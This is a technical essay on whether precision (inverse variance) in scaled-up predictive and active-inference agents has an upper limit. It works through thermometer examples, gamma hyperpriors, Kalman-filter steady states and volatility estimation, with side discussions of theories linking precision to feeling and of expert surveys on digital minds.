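# Whether precision in a scaled-up predictive agent can grow without limit

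## What is precision, and why ask whether it has a limit?

Precision measures how reliable a signal or belief is. In statistics, it is one divided by the variance of a probability distribution, so a narrow distribution has high precision and a wide one has low precision. Precision is central to theories that treat perception as a kind of prediction, an idea that goes back to the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz. In these theories, a brain or a similarly built artificial agent has a generative model, which is a model of how hidden states of the world produce its inputs. The brain or agent uses this model to predict its next input and corrects itself when the prediction fails. A system that perceives, learns and acts this way is called a predictive agent, and the difference between its prediction and what it observes is its prediction error.

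Some errors should count more than others. A surprising shape in good light probably means that something is there, while the same shape in fog may mean nothing, so the agent weights each error by its precision. Whether precision can keep rising without limit as artificial agents of this kind get larger is an engineering question, but it has wider interest because some researchers connect precision with feeling. Nobody seems to have settled the question directly, though several lines of research address parts of it.

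### A room, a thermometer and a belief

Suppose an agent has to estimate the temperature of a room. Before looking at its thermometer, it estimates 20 °C with a variance of 4, which means it expects to be wrong by about two degrees. In this literature, a "belief" is a probability distribution like this one, and need not be conscious. The precision of the belief is the inverse of its variance, 1/4 or 0.25. The thermometer is less noisy. Its errors have a variance of 1, so its precision is 1. It reads 23 °C, so the prediction error is three degrees, and the agent has to decide how much to adjust its estimate in response.

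For bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions there is an exact answer. Mathys, Lomakina and colleagues (2014), in *Uncertainty in perception and the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter*, give it as the simplest case of a method for tracking quantities that change over time:

posterior precision = prior precision + sensory precision

change in belief = (sensory precision ÷ posterior precision) × prediction error

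The new precision is therefore 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The fraction in the second line, called the gain, is 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8, so the belief moves by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 degrees, to 22.4 °C. The belief's variance falls from 4 to 0.8. The gain is the share of a prediction error that is added to the belief, and Mathys and colleagues call it a learning rate. In this simple case it always lies between 0 and 1. With a much worse thermometer, whose errors had a variance of 16, the gain would be 0.2 and the same reading would move the belief by only 0.6 degrees.

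If the agent keeps taking readings with the good thermometer in a room whose temperature never changes, each reading adds 1 to the precision of its belief. The precision is 100.25 after a hundred readings and a little over a million after a million, and the arithmetic sets no upper limit. Meanwhile, the gain falls to about 0.01 by the hundredth reading, so the agent hardly responds to its thermometer any more.

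Precision can thus grow without limit while gain stays below 1, but writers on the subject sometimes confuse the two. Ransom and Fazelpour, in *Three Problems for the Predictive Coding Theory of Attention*, criticise the theory that attention is simply the process of increasing the gain on errors that the brain expects to be precise. In a reply, the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who defends the theory, points out that in Bayesian inference "weights must sum to one", so more weight on one error means less on others. He later writes that "precisions should sum to one". Only the first statement is right. In the room, the reading gets a weight of 0.8 and the prior belief gets 0.2, but the precisions behind those weights are 1 and 0.25, which sum to 1.25. Precisions of 1,000 and 250 would give the same weights. A budget for attention, if there is one, therefore limits how an agent divides its trust,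 but not how large the precisions can be.

### Four quantities with one name

The thermometer's figure of 1 is a sensory precision, the precision that the agent assigns to the noise in its observations. The agent has to estimate this number and may get it wrong. The estimate may also change with the setting. In poor light, for example, an agent has reason to assign a lower precision to what it sees. Part of the estimate can come from a hyperprior, a prior belief about how large a precision is likely to be.

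The 1.25 is a posterior precision, which describes the agent's belief about the hidden state (here, the true temperature) after the latest observation.

A forecast is less precise than the belief it starts from, because the room's temperature may change before the next reading. Suppose it drifts with a variance of 0.2 between readings. Mathys and colleagues call this variance volatility and add it to the agent's existing uncertainty. If the agent's belief about the current temperature has a variance of 0.8, its forecast of the temperature at the next reading has a variance of 1.0. Its predictive precision is therefore 1, compared with 1.25 for the belief. A forecast of the reading itself must also allow for the thermometer's noise, which raises the variance to 2.0 and lowers the precision to 0.5. Measuring the current temperature more precisely would not remove the future drift or the noise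 in the next reading.

A different quantity, policy precision (γ), comes from active inference, a theory on which an agent chooses its actions with the same predictive machinery that it uses to perceive. A policy is a course of action, and γ is the agent's confidence in its own model for choosing one. When γ is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as γ rises, it more reliably chooses the option with the highest value. Suppose turning the heater on scores one point higher in the agent's model than leaving it off. Under the usual rule, which makes the probability of an option proportional to the exponential of γ times its value, the agent turns the heater on 50% of the time when γ is 0, 73% when γ is 1, and more than 99% when γ is 5. Raising γ from 5 to 500 barely changes what the agent does, because the probability is already close to its maximum of 100%.

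Some evidence suggests that people's decisiveness follows a quantity of this kind. Mathys and colleagues fitted several models to 320 choices by one person in a learning task. A model in which choices became more random as the person's estimate of volatility rose explained the data better than one with fixed randomness, by a factor of about 1,500. A version that tied decisiveness to predictive precision did nearly as well. One person's data is very limited evidence, and Mathys and colleagues present it as a demonstration of their method. It shows how precision in perception could influence precision in action, though the two are separate quantities.

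So we have to specify which precision we mean when we ask whether it has a limit. A belief about something constant can become more precise for as long as evidence arrives, but we can't infer from this whether there is a limit to γ or to the precision of forecasts of a drifting temperature.

### Precision has units

Variance is measured in the square of the agent's unit, and precision in the inverse of that square. If a robot knows its position to within about 10 centimetres, the variance in metres is 0.01 and the precision is 100. In millimetres, the variance is 10,000 and the precision is 0.0001. Changing the unit divides the precision by a million without changing how much the robot knows about its position.

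The gain does not change, because it is a ratio of two precisions in the same unit and the factor of a million cancels. The robot corrects itself by the same distance whichever unit its programmer uses.

Because precision depends on units, a precision of 10,000 means nothing without one, and comparing the precision of a belief about temperature with that of a belief about position makes no more sense than comparing degrees with metres. If precision is to represent something inside the agent, such as how strongly it feels, it must be expressed in a way that does not depend on the units, such as a ratio of precisions or a comparison with a fixed reference level. Policy precision, γ, does not depend on metres or millimetres, but it does depend on the scale of the values that an agent attaches to its options. Doubling all those values and halving γ leaves the agent's choices exactly the same.

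### Why a limit would matter

Valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a feeling. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) distinguishes the feeling itself from functional valence, meaning states that play the same role in a system whether or not the system consciously experiences them. Theories that use precision to explain valence are usually meant to explain both.

Solms (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, proposes that rising uncertainty about a biological need feels bad and falling uncertainty feels good. Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, apply this idea to an artificial agent in a simple virtual world, which has to satisfy three competing needs with only limited information about them. They suggest that the agent's fluctuating confidence in its own survival is the physical basis of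 its affect. They do not claim to have shown that it feels anything, and they concede that behaviour alone could never show it. Other papers link feeling to policy precision. *Consciousness in active inference* bases felt experience on an agent's estimate of how precise its own model for action is, and *Born to act* describes a measure of feeling that tracks confidence in policies. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, define valence by how fast the fit between an agent's model and its inputs is improving or worsening, rather than by any level of precision.

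Researchers in a separate literature ask how intense the feelings of artificial minds could become. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) list nine ways in which such minds might get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. One, which they present as more speculative, is a wider hedonic range that could include states of bliss human brains cannot produce.

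They support it with an argument from evolution. If the intensity of pleasure and pain governs how hard an animal tries to get or avoid something, natural selection should match that intensity to what is at stake. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments in a fire, but no meal or mating gains it nearly as much so quickly. Natural selection should therefore have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. An engineer would not face that pressure, and could build a mind whose pleasures were as intense as our worst pains.

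I find no step in that argument that would take intensity past the level which pain already reaches.

Shulman and Bostrom say only that bliss or misery further outside human experience "might also be possible". They also consider whether intensity has a natural maximum, such as a feeling that takes up a mind's whole attention and overrides every other concern. They suggest that a larger mind might still contain more of this experience. That may be so, but having more experience in total differs from having a more intense experience.

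Precision would offer another route to unlimited intensity of feeling if intensity rises with precision without levelling off and precision can rise without limit. Shulman and Bostrom do not propose this link, which is inferred from two separate literatures, and both conditions are open to doubt. Intensity might depend on the gain, which cannot exceed 1, or on changes in precision instead of its level. Solms and colleagues hold that an agent with perfect access to its own state would have no place for subjectivity, so on their view endless precision might end feeling instead of heightening it. The research organisation Rethink Priorities, in a study of how strongly different animals feel, also found no good objective measure of intensity, which makes it hard to test whether intensity depends on precision at all.

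Experts take the prospect of machines with subjective experience seriously, but give much less weight to machines that feel vastly more than humans do. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise in early 2025 about computer systems capable of subjective experience, or "digital minds". The median estimates were a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle, a 50% chance that someone will have created one by 2050, and a 65% chance by 2100. Assuming that the first digital mind arrives by 2040, the median participant expected minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare to account for 7.5% of all digital welfare ten years later. The most common answer was zero. Some participants saw no clear upper limit to a digital mind's welfare, while others doubted that welfare grows in step with computing power, or that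 "1,000 times" means anything here. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who already find the subject important.

Other groups also distinguish between present and future AI systems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate was a 1% chance that AI with subjective experience existed in 2024 and a 70% chance that it will exist by 2100. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports that, of 247 respondents recruited through two consciousness conferences, 6% counted some current AI systems as conscious and 39% counted some future ones.

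### Cannot, should not, and at what cost

"Precision has a limit" can mean three things, and the thermometer example can distinguish them. Suppose a programmer enters 100 for the sensory precision when the true figure is 1. The update still runs normally. The gain is 0.998, the belief moves almost all the way to 23 °C, and the agent now gives its belief a precision of 100.25, as if its typical error were a tenth of a degree.

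Precision has a ceiling only if some fact about the agent or its world rules out anything higher. Here the only such limit is the largest number the computer can store, which doesn't rule out the 100. A lower ceiling applies only if the agent is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its actual errors. With this prior belief, this thermometer and a single reading, a well-calibrated agent's precision cannot exceed 1.25.

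Saying that precision *should not* exceed some level sets a standard. If the aim is to estimate temperatures well, the best value for the sensory precision is 1, and 100 is overprecision, meaning more precision than the actual errors justify. An agent can fail to meet that standard, as this one does.

The claim about *cost* concerns the consequences of the wrong setting. Over many such rooms, the misinformed agent's squared error would average about 1, which is a hundred times what it expects and roughly a quarter more than the 0.8 it would have had with the right setting. This loss could bring the precision back down only if something responded to it, such as a learning rule, a designer or a competitor. A designer who cared more about intense feeling than accurate temperature estimates might accept the loss.

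## How does a predictive agent decide how precise to be?

The agent with the misconfigured thermometer was overconfident because its programmer gave it the wrong sensory precision. Most predictive agents have to estimate their sensory precision themselves from their prediction errors, and an error has more than one possible cause.

If the thermometer reads three degrees higher than the agent predicted, the room may have warmed up, in which case the agent should change its belief about the room. Or the thermometer may be noisier than the agent assumed, in which case the agent should lower the precision it assigns to the thermometer and mostly keep its belief about the room. The agent can't tell which is true from one reading, so it needs a prior belief about how noisy thermometers usually are, called a hyperprior.

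### Expected precision

According to Hohwy (2014), the brain holds hyperpriors alongside its expectations about the next signal. In one of his examples, the sound in a listener's headphones turns blurry. If the listener knows the battery is running out, they can explain the drop in precision and expect it to continue. That explanation could be wrong, since the problem might be in the listener's ear.

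A commenter asked Hohwy what determines whether a system distrusts a signal or revises its prediction when the two disagree. Hohwy answered that the system has to use the priors it has at the time, for precisions as well as for the signal itself, and will sometimes get things wrong. Someone who glimpses a sheep at dusk may take it for a dog, when they should have given less weight to what they saw and more to their knowledge that the area is full of sheep. A few days of exploring the fields would correct the mistake. This answer relies heavily on learning over time, and whether learning also keeps precision within bounds depends on the details of how learning works.

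In *The many faces of precision*, the philosopher Andy Clark (2013) describes expectations about precision that change with the task as well as with the quality of the signal. Imagined movement is an example. On this theory, predicting that your arm will move is what makes it move, so imagining a reach for a cup ought to make you reach for it. Clark adopts a solution from the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, in which the brain turns down the weight on error signals from the arm while it imagines the movement. The brain does this to suit the task, although the nerves in the arm have become no noisier. Evidence about noise does not obviously limit a weight that an agent can change for its own purposes.

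The stakes may matter too. Ransom and Fazelpour imagine someone who walks past a house where an unfriendly Doberman is in the yard one day in twenty. The walker doesn't expect to see the dog but checks the yard every time, because being startled is so unpleasant. Hohwy replies that if the walker were confident that the dog appeared only every twentieth day, they would have no reason to look on the other nineteen, so they must keep looking because they are uncertain about the dog's habits. That reply works if the dog appears on a fixed schedule, but if it appears at random, checking every day is worthwhile however well the walker knows the odds. So an account of how much weight a signal gets probably needs to include how bad it would be to miss something, as well as how reliable the signal is.

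Researchers also don't yet know how far real brains form expectations about precision. *Expectations About Precision Bias Metacognition and Awareness* points out that people can predict how confident they will be in a decision, but that they don't need to track the reliability of incoming signals to do so. This is easier to study in artificial agents, because a builder can write the precision estimate into the program and watch it change.

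### How a hyperprior responds to evidence

Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Stochastic Fault-tolerant Control using Precision Learning and Active Inference*, simulated a robot arm with two joints that learned the precision of its sensors as it moved. Eight seconds into the run, the position sensor on the first joint froze. As the gap between the sensor's readings and the arm's estimates grew, the arm lowered the sensor's precision. The mean squared error in the arm's estimate of that joint's position was 0.0036 without any protection against faults and about 0.00005 with precision learning. A method that detected the fault and set the sensor's precision to zero reduced the error to about 0.000006, but its designers had to work out a threshold from data beforehand.

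The arm kept only a single best guess for each precision. As an improvement, Baioumy and colleagues suggest treating the precision as an unknown quantity with a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that must be positive. A gamma distribution has two settings, a shape *a* and a rate *b*, and its average is *a* ÷ *b*. Each new error adds ½ to the shape and half of the squared error to the rate. After *n* errors whose squares add up to *S*, therefore,

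expected precision = (*a* + *n*/2) ÷ (*b* + *S*/2)

For example, suppose an agent starts with *a* = *b* = 1, so it expects a precision of 1. The true precision is 100, so the typical error is a tenth of a unit and the average squared error is 0.01. A hundred squared errors then add up to about 1. The table gives the agent's estimate in this case and in the extreme case where every prediction is exactly right.

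| Observations | Estimate with typical errors | Estimate with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 34 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 98 | 5,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.98 | 500,001 |

The formula gives the same answer as if the agent had already seen 2*a* errors whose squares added up to 2*b*. Here that means two imaginary errors of one unit each. A one-unit error is ten times the typical real error, so its square equals about a hundred typical squared errors added together. This is why the estimate has only reached 34 after a hundred observations. After 10,000, the imaginary errors hardly affect the estimate.

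A stronger hyperprior takes longer to overcome. With *a* = *b* = 1,000, the agent still starts by expecting a precision of 1, but its estimate reaches only 5.7 after 10,000 typical errors, 83.5 after a million, and 99.8 after a hundred million. In the first column of estimates, the real noise in the signal eventually stops the rise.

In the last column, where there is no real noise, the estimate rises by a half with every observation, without limit. The hyperprior still keeps it finite after any given number of observations. Without one, the natural estimate of precision is *n* ÷ *S*, which means dividing by zero if the first prediction is perfect. Artificial neural networks that learn their own precision can run into a related problem called variance collapse. With the hyperprior, the estimate after *n* observations cannot exceed (*a* + *n*/2) ÷ *b*. For this agent, that limit is 51 after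 a hundred observations, and it rises with each further observation.

Hohwy doubts that the error-free case ever happens, because some noise is always irreducible. That seems right for animals. But an artificial agent might operate in a simulated world that it can predict exactly, or have a thermometer that rounds to the nearest degree and reads 20 °C all day. A broken sensor could have the same effect. The robot detected its frozen sensor because the arm was moving. If the arm had been still, the frozen reading would have kept matching the robot's belief about the arm, and the robot would have had no reason to lower the sensor's precision.

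### Two ways to make a ceiling last

A hyperprior sets a permanent ceiling on precision if it excludes high values. In Bayesian updating, a value that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. If the hyperprior excludes values above 60 and the true precision is 100, the estimate climbs towards 60 but stays below it. Engineers sometimes set a similar limit for practical reasons. Baioumy and colleagues mention setting a lower bound on variance to keep it positive, and a variance that can't go below 0.01 means a precision that can't go above 100. In both cases the ceiling depends on a number that someone chose and could change.

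The other way is to discard old evidence. If the agent applies the same hyperprior to only its latest 100 observations and makes no errors, its precision estimate rises to 51 and stays there. Forgetting is useful because a signal's noise can change, which makes old errors a poor guide to the present. Baioumy and colleagues also suggest learning from the last few observations together, but their reason is that using only one makes the arm's estimates noisy.

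Because of this ceiling, the same agent would always underestimate a signal with a true precision of 100. With typical errors, its estimate would stay at around 34. A longer memory would make the estimate more accurate but would also raise the ceiling. With a memory of 10,000 observations, the error-free estimate would stop at 5,001.

The estimate also depends on what the agent forgets. If, instead of keeping a fixed number of observations, the agent lets all past evidence fade by 1% at each step but the hyperprior doesn't fade, the error-free estimate levels off at 51 again. If the hyperprior fades too, the estimate passes a million after a thousand perfect predictions, compared with 501 for an agent that forgets nothing. It grows this large because the hyperprior's two imaginary errors were the only errors on record, and the agent has forgotten them. A designer who adds forgetting to limit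 an agent's confidence could therefore make it far more overconfident.

### Precision for categories

The gamma calculation applies to signals that vary along a scale, with bell-shaped noise. Many predictions concern categories instead, such as whether a coin will land heads or tails. In *Prediction error weighting*, Kwisthout (2017) argues that the usual notion of precision is less usable for such predictions, and derives the weight on a prediction error from a different kind of hyperprior.

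This hyperprior is a belief about a probability, in this case the chance of heads. Two numbers describe it, α for heads and β for tails, and the agent predicts heads with probability α ÷ (α + β). Each time the coin lands on heads, α goes up by one. Kwisthout defines the weighted prediction error as the amount by which an observation changes the hyperprior, using a standard measure of how much two distributions differ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The same measure gives the unweighted error, the difference between what the agent predicted and what it saw. Dividing the first by the second gives the weight:

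*W* = 1 + (*H*(α) − *H*(α + β)) ÷ ln((α + β) ÷ α)

where *H*(*n*) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/*n*. When α and β are both 1, the weight is about 0.28. When they are both 10 it is 0.035, and when they are both 100 it is 0.0036. The unweighted error is the same each time, because the agent always gives heads a probability of one half. After about two hundred tosses, heads is as unpredictable as ever, but seeing it teaches the agent almost nothing.

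Kwisthout's weight therefore falls as evidence accumulates, whereas for Hohwy and Clark a more precise signal gets more weight. I don't think the two accounts contradict each other. Hohwy and Clark are concerned with how noisy a signal is, and Kwisthout with how much the agent still has to learn from it. Kwisthout's weight falls for the same reason as the gain did in the room of constant temperature. *Precision weighting of prediction errors* (2018), seminar slides on the same formula, separates the precision of a prediction, which concerns how uncertain the outcome is, from the precision of the prediction error, which concerns how much of that uncertainty is inherent in the process. The agent can become arbitrarily certain that the coin is fair without getting better at predicting the next toss.

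When an agent predicts categories, precision also depends on how detailed the prediction is. *To be precise, the details don't matter* (Kwisthout, Bekkering and van Rooij) describes the precision of such predictions using entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. Predicting whether a die will land on an odd or even number involves one bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. Predicting the exact number involves about 2.6 bits, so that prediction is less precise. An agent can therefore make its predictions more precise just by making them less detailed, although it then learns less when they come true.

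A prediction about categories has a maximum precision, which is certainty, because entropy cannot fall below zero. This limit follows from the mathematics, unlike those that designers impose. An agent can reach it very easily, for example by predicting only that a die will land on some number from one to six.

### What fixes the hyperprior?

The illustrative agent started with *a* = *b* = 1. If it learned those values, it must have had a prior belief about them too, which needed its own settings, and so on. Hohwy thinks the brain has no separate monitor for noise, only "learning of means and precisions all the way up the hierarchy". Repeated updating brings the priors at each level into line with the true frequencies in the environment. This explains how an agent could get good settings, but any real hierarchy has a top level, where something other than a higher level has to set the numbers.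 That could be the designer in a machine or evolution in an animal. The same problem arises for policy precision, which active inference models often give its own gamma hyperprior.

In the gamma case, extra levels of hyperpriors loosen the control on precision. Suppose the agent is also unsure about *b* and gives it a gamma distribution with a shape of 3 and a rate of 3, so that *b* still averages 1. After a hundred typical errors, the agent estimates a precision of about 94 instead of 34. It gets close to the true precision much sooner because it has learned that its original *b* was much too high for this signal.

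The extra level helps the agent learn in a noisy world, but it is a disadvantage when there are no errors. Every perfect prediction is then also evidence that *b* is close to zero, and only *b* was keeping the estimate finite. By the fourth perfect prediction, the expected precision is infinite. Other choices of hyperprior would behave differently, but this example shows that adding levels doesn't necessarily restrain precision.

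### A single precision that scales the rest

*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) proposes a model that avoids a separate hyperprior for every signal. An agent estimates a hidden state from a series of cues, or pieces of evidence. Each cue has a fixed reliability relative to the others, and the agent multiplies all these reliabilities, and the precision of its prior belief, by a single "meta-precision", τ. The agent is unsure of τ, so it puts a gamma hyperprior on it and updates this in the same way as the illustrative agent, with each cue adding ½ to the shape and a weighted squared error to the rate.

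Since τ multiplies both the prior and the cues, it cancels out of the gain, just as a change of units does. In this model, an enormous precision therefore need not distort the agent's best estimate, though it could make the agent much too sure of it.

The hyperprior's main effect is to make the agent stop looking at evidence, and it doesn't cap τ. Active inference agents choose the option with the lowest expected free energy, a score that combines how well the option should turn out with what the agent expects to learn from it. Bogdan's version adds a penalty for how far the cues have moved the agent's belief about τ from its hyperprior. If the agent is very unsure about τ, each cue moves that belief a lot, and the penalty soon exceeds the value of what the cue reveals about the hidden state. In simulations with 30 cues available, the best number to use fell from 30 when the hyperprior had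 a variance of 0.05 to 5 when it had a variance of 2.

Stopping early could limit precision indirectly, though Bogdan doesn't make this argument. An agent that starts with a shape and rate of 1 and stops after five cues can't raise its estimate of τ above 4 during that decision. But if it carried its updated belief into the next decision, it would start with less uncertainty relative to the size of τ, so it would have less reason to stop early, and the limit would loosen as it gained experience.

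Whether the agent should stop at all depends on a questionable choice about how to value information. The agent can learn from a cue about both the hidden state and the cue's reliability. Bogdan treats the first kind of learning as a benefit and the second as a drawback, even though the two terms have the same sign in the paper's formula for expected free energy. If learning about the cue's reliability were also valuable to the agent, this reason for stopping would disappear. Bogdan acknowledges that the result would "dissolve" for an agent that maximised expected utility instead. The shape of the hyperprior may also matter. Bogdan chose the gamma distribution because it makes the mathematics tractable, and leaves open how alternatives would change the point at which stopping early becomes worthwhile.

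Bogdan tested the idea on seven large language models, using 7,875 responses in which the models reasoned at various lengths before answering. If the idea is right, more reasoning should hurt on questions where a model can't tell how reliable its own reasoning is, such as ethical dilemmas and forecasts of one-off events. Accuracy on these questions fell by an estimated 17.3 percentage points (95% credible interval 7.7 to 25.5), while control questions with definite answers showed no such loss. The effect was clear in the capable mid-sized and large models, weaker in the two frontier systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models. These results are good evidence that longer reasoning can make answers worse, but much weaker evidence for the hyperprior, because Bogdan sorted the questions by type and could not measure τ inside a language model. A model might also do worse because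 a longer chain of reasoning gives it more chances to make a mistake.

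## Does a changing world put a limit on precision?

When the room's temperature was constant, the precision of the agent's belief grew without limit, in proportion to the number of readings, because old readings were as informative as new ones. If the temperature drifts, old readings go out of date, so the agent gains some precision from each reading but loses some between readings.

### Where precision settles

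Suppose the temperature changes by a random amount between readings, with a variance of *q*, and the thermometer's errors have a variance of *r*. The volatility is then *q*, and the true sensory precision is 1/*r*. Engineers track quantities like this temperature with the Kalman filter. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* (Piray and Daw, 2021) uses the filter as the starting point for a theory of how people and animals learn.

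If the agent's belief has a variance of *P* after one reading, the drift raises the variance to *P* + *q* before the next. The next reading then adds 1/*r* to the precision. At first the readings add more precision than the drift removes, because a vague belief has little precision to lose. As the belief sharpens, the same drift costs it more. Eventually the loss equals the gain from each reading, and *P* stops changing. At that point,

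1/*P* = 1/(*P* + *q*) + 1/*r*

Multiplying this out gives *P*² + *qP* − *qr* = 0, which has one positive solution:

*P* = (−*q* + √(*q*² + 4*qr*)) ÷ 2

If *r* is 1 and *q* is 0.01, so that the temperature typically moves by a tenth of a degree between readings, *P* is about 0.095. The precision of the belief settles at about 10.5 and the gain at about 0.095. If an agent starts with a variance of 4, its precision reaches 10.1 after twenty readings. In the constant room, its precision would have reached 20.25 by then and would still be rising.

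A steadier room allows a more precise belief. When *q* is a hundred times lower, at 0.0001, precision settles at about 100, which is only ten times higher, because *P* is close to √(*qr*) whenever the drift is small compared with the noise. Any drift, however slight, eventually stops precision from growing.

### The ceiling is on forecasts

A better thermometer improves the precision of the agent's belief about the current temperature and of its forecast of the temperature at the next reading, but not equally. In the table, *q* stays at 0.01 while the noise decreases.

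| Noise variance, *r* | Posterior precision | Gain | Predictive precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 0.095 | 9.5 |
| 0.01 | 162 | 0.62 | 61.8 |
| 0.0001 | 10,099 | 0.990 | 99.0 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,100 | 0.9999 | 99.99 |

As the sensor improves, posterior precision keeps rising, but predictive precision only approaches 100. The forecast's variance is *P* + *q*, where *P* is the posterior variance and *q* is the variance added by changes in the world. Because *P* is always above zero, predictive precision is always below 1/*q*, which is 100 here. For a well-calibrated agent, this limit comes from the world rather than from a number that a designer chose. If the changes are truly random, no sensor or amount of computing power can raise it.

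A changing world does not by itself limit how precisely an agent can know the present. But as the weight the agent gives its latest reading (the gain) approaches 1, everything it learned earlier becomes nearly useless.

The ceiling also falls as the agent forecasts further ahead. Mathys and colleagues multiply the volatility by the time between observations, because the variance of a random walk grows in proportion to time. In the room with a *q* of 0.01, precision must be below 10 for a forecast ten readings ahead and below 1 for a forecast a hundred readings ahead.

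By the same rule, an agent can predict its next reading more precisely if it takes readings more often. If it reads its thermometer ten times as often, the temperature drifts only a tenth as much between readings, and the ceiling on the precision of its forecast for the next reading rises from 100 to 1,000. The ceiling for its forecast an hour ahead stays the same. A faster artificial agent could therefore make more and more precise predictions over shorter and shorter intervals without being able to predict any further ahead.

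### Sudden changes

Many things stay the same for a long time and then change all at once. *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise* (Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a friend who walks to a coffee shop every day. The friend's arrival times vary around a stable average until a new bridge opens and shortens the walk. In the paper's model, the hidden state has a fixed probability at each step of jumping to a new value, drawn at random from the agent's original prior. Otherwise it does not change.

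Between jumps, the agent's belief sharpens as it did in the constant room. The precision of its forecasts still has a ceiling, because a jump could come before the next reading. If the probability of a jump is 1% and the prior has a variance of 4, the forecast's variance is always above 0.04, so its precision is always below 25. But a single precision value describes such a forecast badly, because the agent is nearly certain of one value, with a 1% chance of something quite different.

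In the drifting room, the gain is the same however large the error. Here it isn't. Liakoni and colleagues show that exact Bayesian learning mixes two beliefs, one that adds the new reading to everything learned so far and one that starts again from the prior and the new reading alone. The weight on starting again is

*mS* ÷ (1 + *mS*)

where *S* is how many times more probable the reading would be after a jump than without one, and *m* is the probability of a jump divided by the probability of no jump. Suppose the agent believes that the room is at 20 °C, with a variance of 0.01, and its prior is also centred on 20 °C. With the usual thermometer and a 1% chance of a jump, a reading of 23 °C puts about 14% of the weight on starting again, while a reading of 25 °C puts 99% on it.

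A very precise belief therefore needn't make an agent slow to respond, as long as the agent allows for sudden change. If it assigns zero probability to a jump, *m* is also zero, and no reading, however surprising, will make it start again.

### How an agent estimates volatility

So far the agent has known how quickly its world changes. Usually it has to estimate this, and the speed of change may itself vary. The hierarchical Gaussian filter, whose simplest case gave the gain for the thermometer, handles this by adding a belief about the temperature's volatility one level above the agent's belief about the temperature.

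Mathys and colleagues model the temperature as moving in random steps with a variance of exp(*κx* + *ω*), where *x* is the higher-level state, *ω* sets the baseline volatility, and *κ* sets how strongly *x* affects the volatility. The exponential keeps the variance positive. Since *x* also moves in random steps, the volatility can rise and fall. A third level can control the size of *x*'s steps, and so on up to a top level, where the step size is constant.

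Before each reading, the agent makes a forecast:

predictive precision = 1 ÷ (previous posterior variance + estimated volatility)

When the reading arrives, the agent updates its belief about the temperature in the usual way. It then checks whether the belief moved about as much as it should have:

volatility error = (new posterior variance + (change in belief)²) ÷ (previous posterior variance + estimated volatility) − 1

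If this is above zero, the temperature seems to have moved more than the agent expected, so the higher level raises its estimate of volatility. That makes the next forecast less precise, so the next reading has a larger gain.

In the room with a *q* of 0.01 and an *r* of 1, a reading about 1.05 degrees off, the typical error, gives a volatility error of zero. A reading three degrees off gives 0.68. A perfect prediction gives −0.095, the lowest possible value here. One three-degree error therefore roughly cancels seven perfect predictions. This asymmetry helps restrain precision because an agent loses confidence in its world's stability much faster than it gains it.

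The original method uses an approximate formula to update the precision of the higher level's belief. Mathys, Legrand and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust Volatility Updates for Hierarchical Gaussian Filtering* that this formula can produce a negative precision, which is impossible and makes the program stop with an error. This happens when the agent was very sure of something and turns out to be very wrong.

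Suppose someone leaves a window open in the drifting room in winter, and the thermometer reads 0 °C when the agent expected 20 °C. If *κ* is 1 and the agent's forecast of *x* has a variance of 1, the original formula gives the higher level a precision of −0.32.

The 2026 method keeps the precision above zero by leaving out the term that can make it negative, but it sets no upper limit. It also makes a second approximation, near the level of volatility that would explain the surprise, and blends the two approximations according to how well each fits. In the example, this raises the volatility estimate from 0.01 to about 0.26, and predictive precision falls from 9.5 to about 2.8. When Mathys, Legrand and colleagues ran both versions on the same series of 320 observations with 32,761 settings, the original finished for 77.3% of the settings and the new one for all of them.

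### Predictable change

Volatility depends on what the agent knows as well as on the world. If the heating comes on at six every morning, an agent that doesn't know this will treat the rise in temperature as random drift. An agent that knows the timetable can predict the rise, so it counts only the changes it still can't predict as volatility. Its lower *q* raises the limit on how precise its forecasts can be.

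The original filter could not represent this, because its higher levels could only affect how much a lower state varied. *The generalized Hierarchical Gaussian Filter* (Weber, Waade and colleagues, 2023) lets a higher-level state also affect a lower state's value, as the timetable affects the temperature. The formula for predictive precision has the same form as before, with the total estimated volatility in the denominator.

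Several higher-level states can contribute to that total at once, and one such state can affect many lower ones. An agent could therefore have a general belief about how fast everything is changing, and a surprise in one area could lower the precision of its forecasts in others. Builders can combine these units into deep networks, although a reviewer for the journal *eLife* called the examples in *The generalized Hierarchical Gaussian Filter* "extremely simple".

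Better models can raise the limit on precision only as far as the world is predictable. If some of the temperature's movement really is random, no model of its causes can predict that part. But the agent may find it hard to tell whether a change was random or had a cause it hasn't found yet.

### When the limit recedes

The filter can only use its own estimate of volatility. If the true *q* is 0.01 but the agent estimates it at 0.0001, the agent will assign its belief a precision of about 100, and the apparent ceiling on the precision of its forecasts will rise from 100 to 10,000. Its actual squared error will average about 0.5, which corresponds to a precision of only 2. With the correct estimate, it would have reached a precision of 10.5 using the same thermometer. As the estimate approaches zero, the apparent ceiling rises without limit, even though the room drifts as much as ever.

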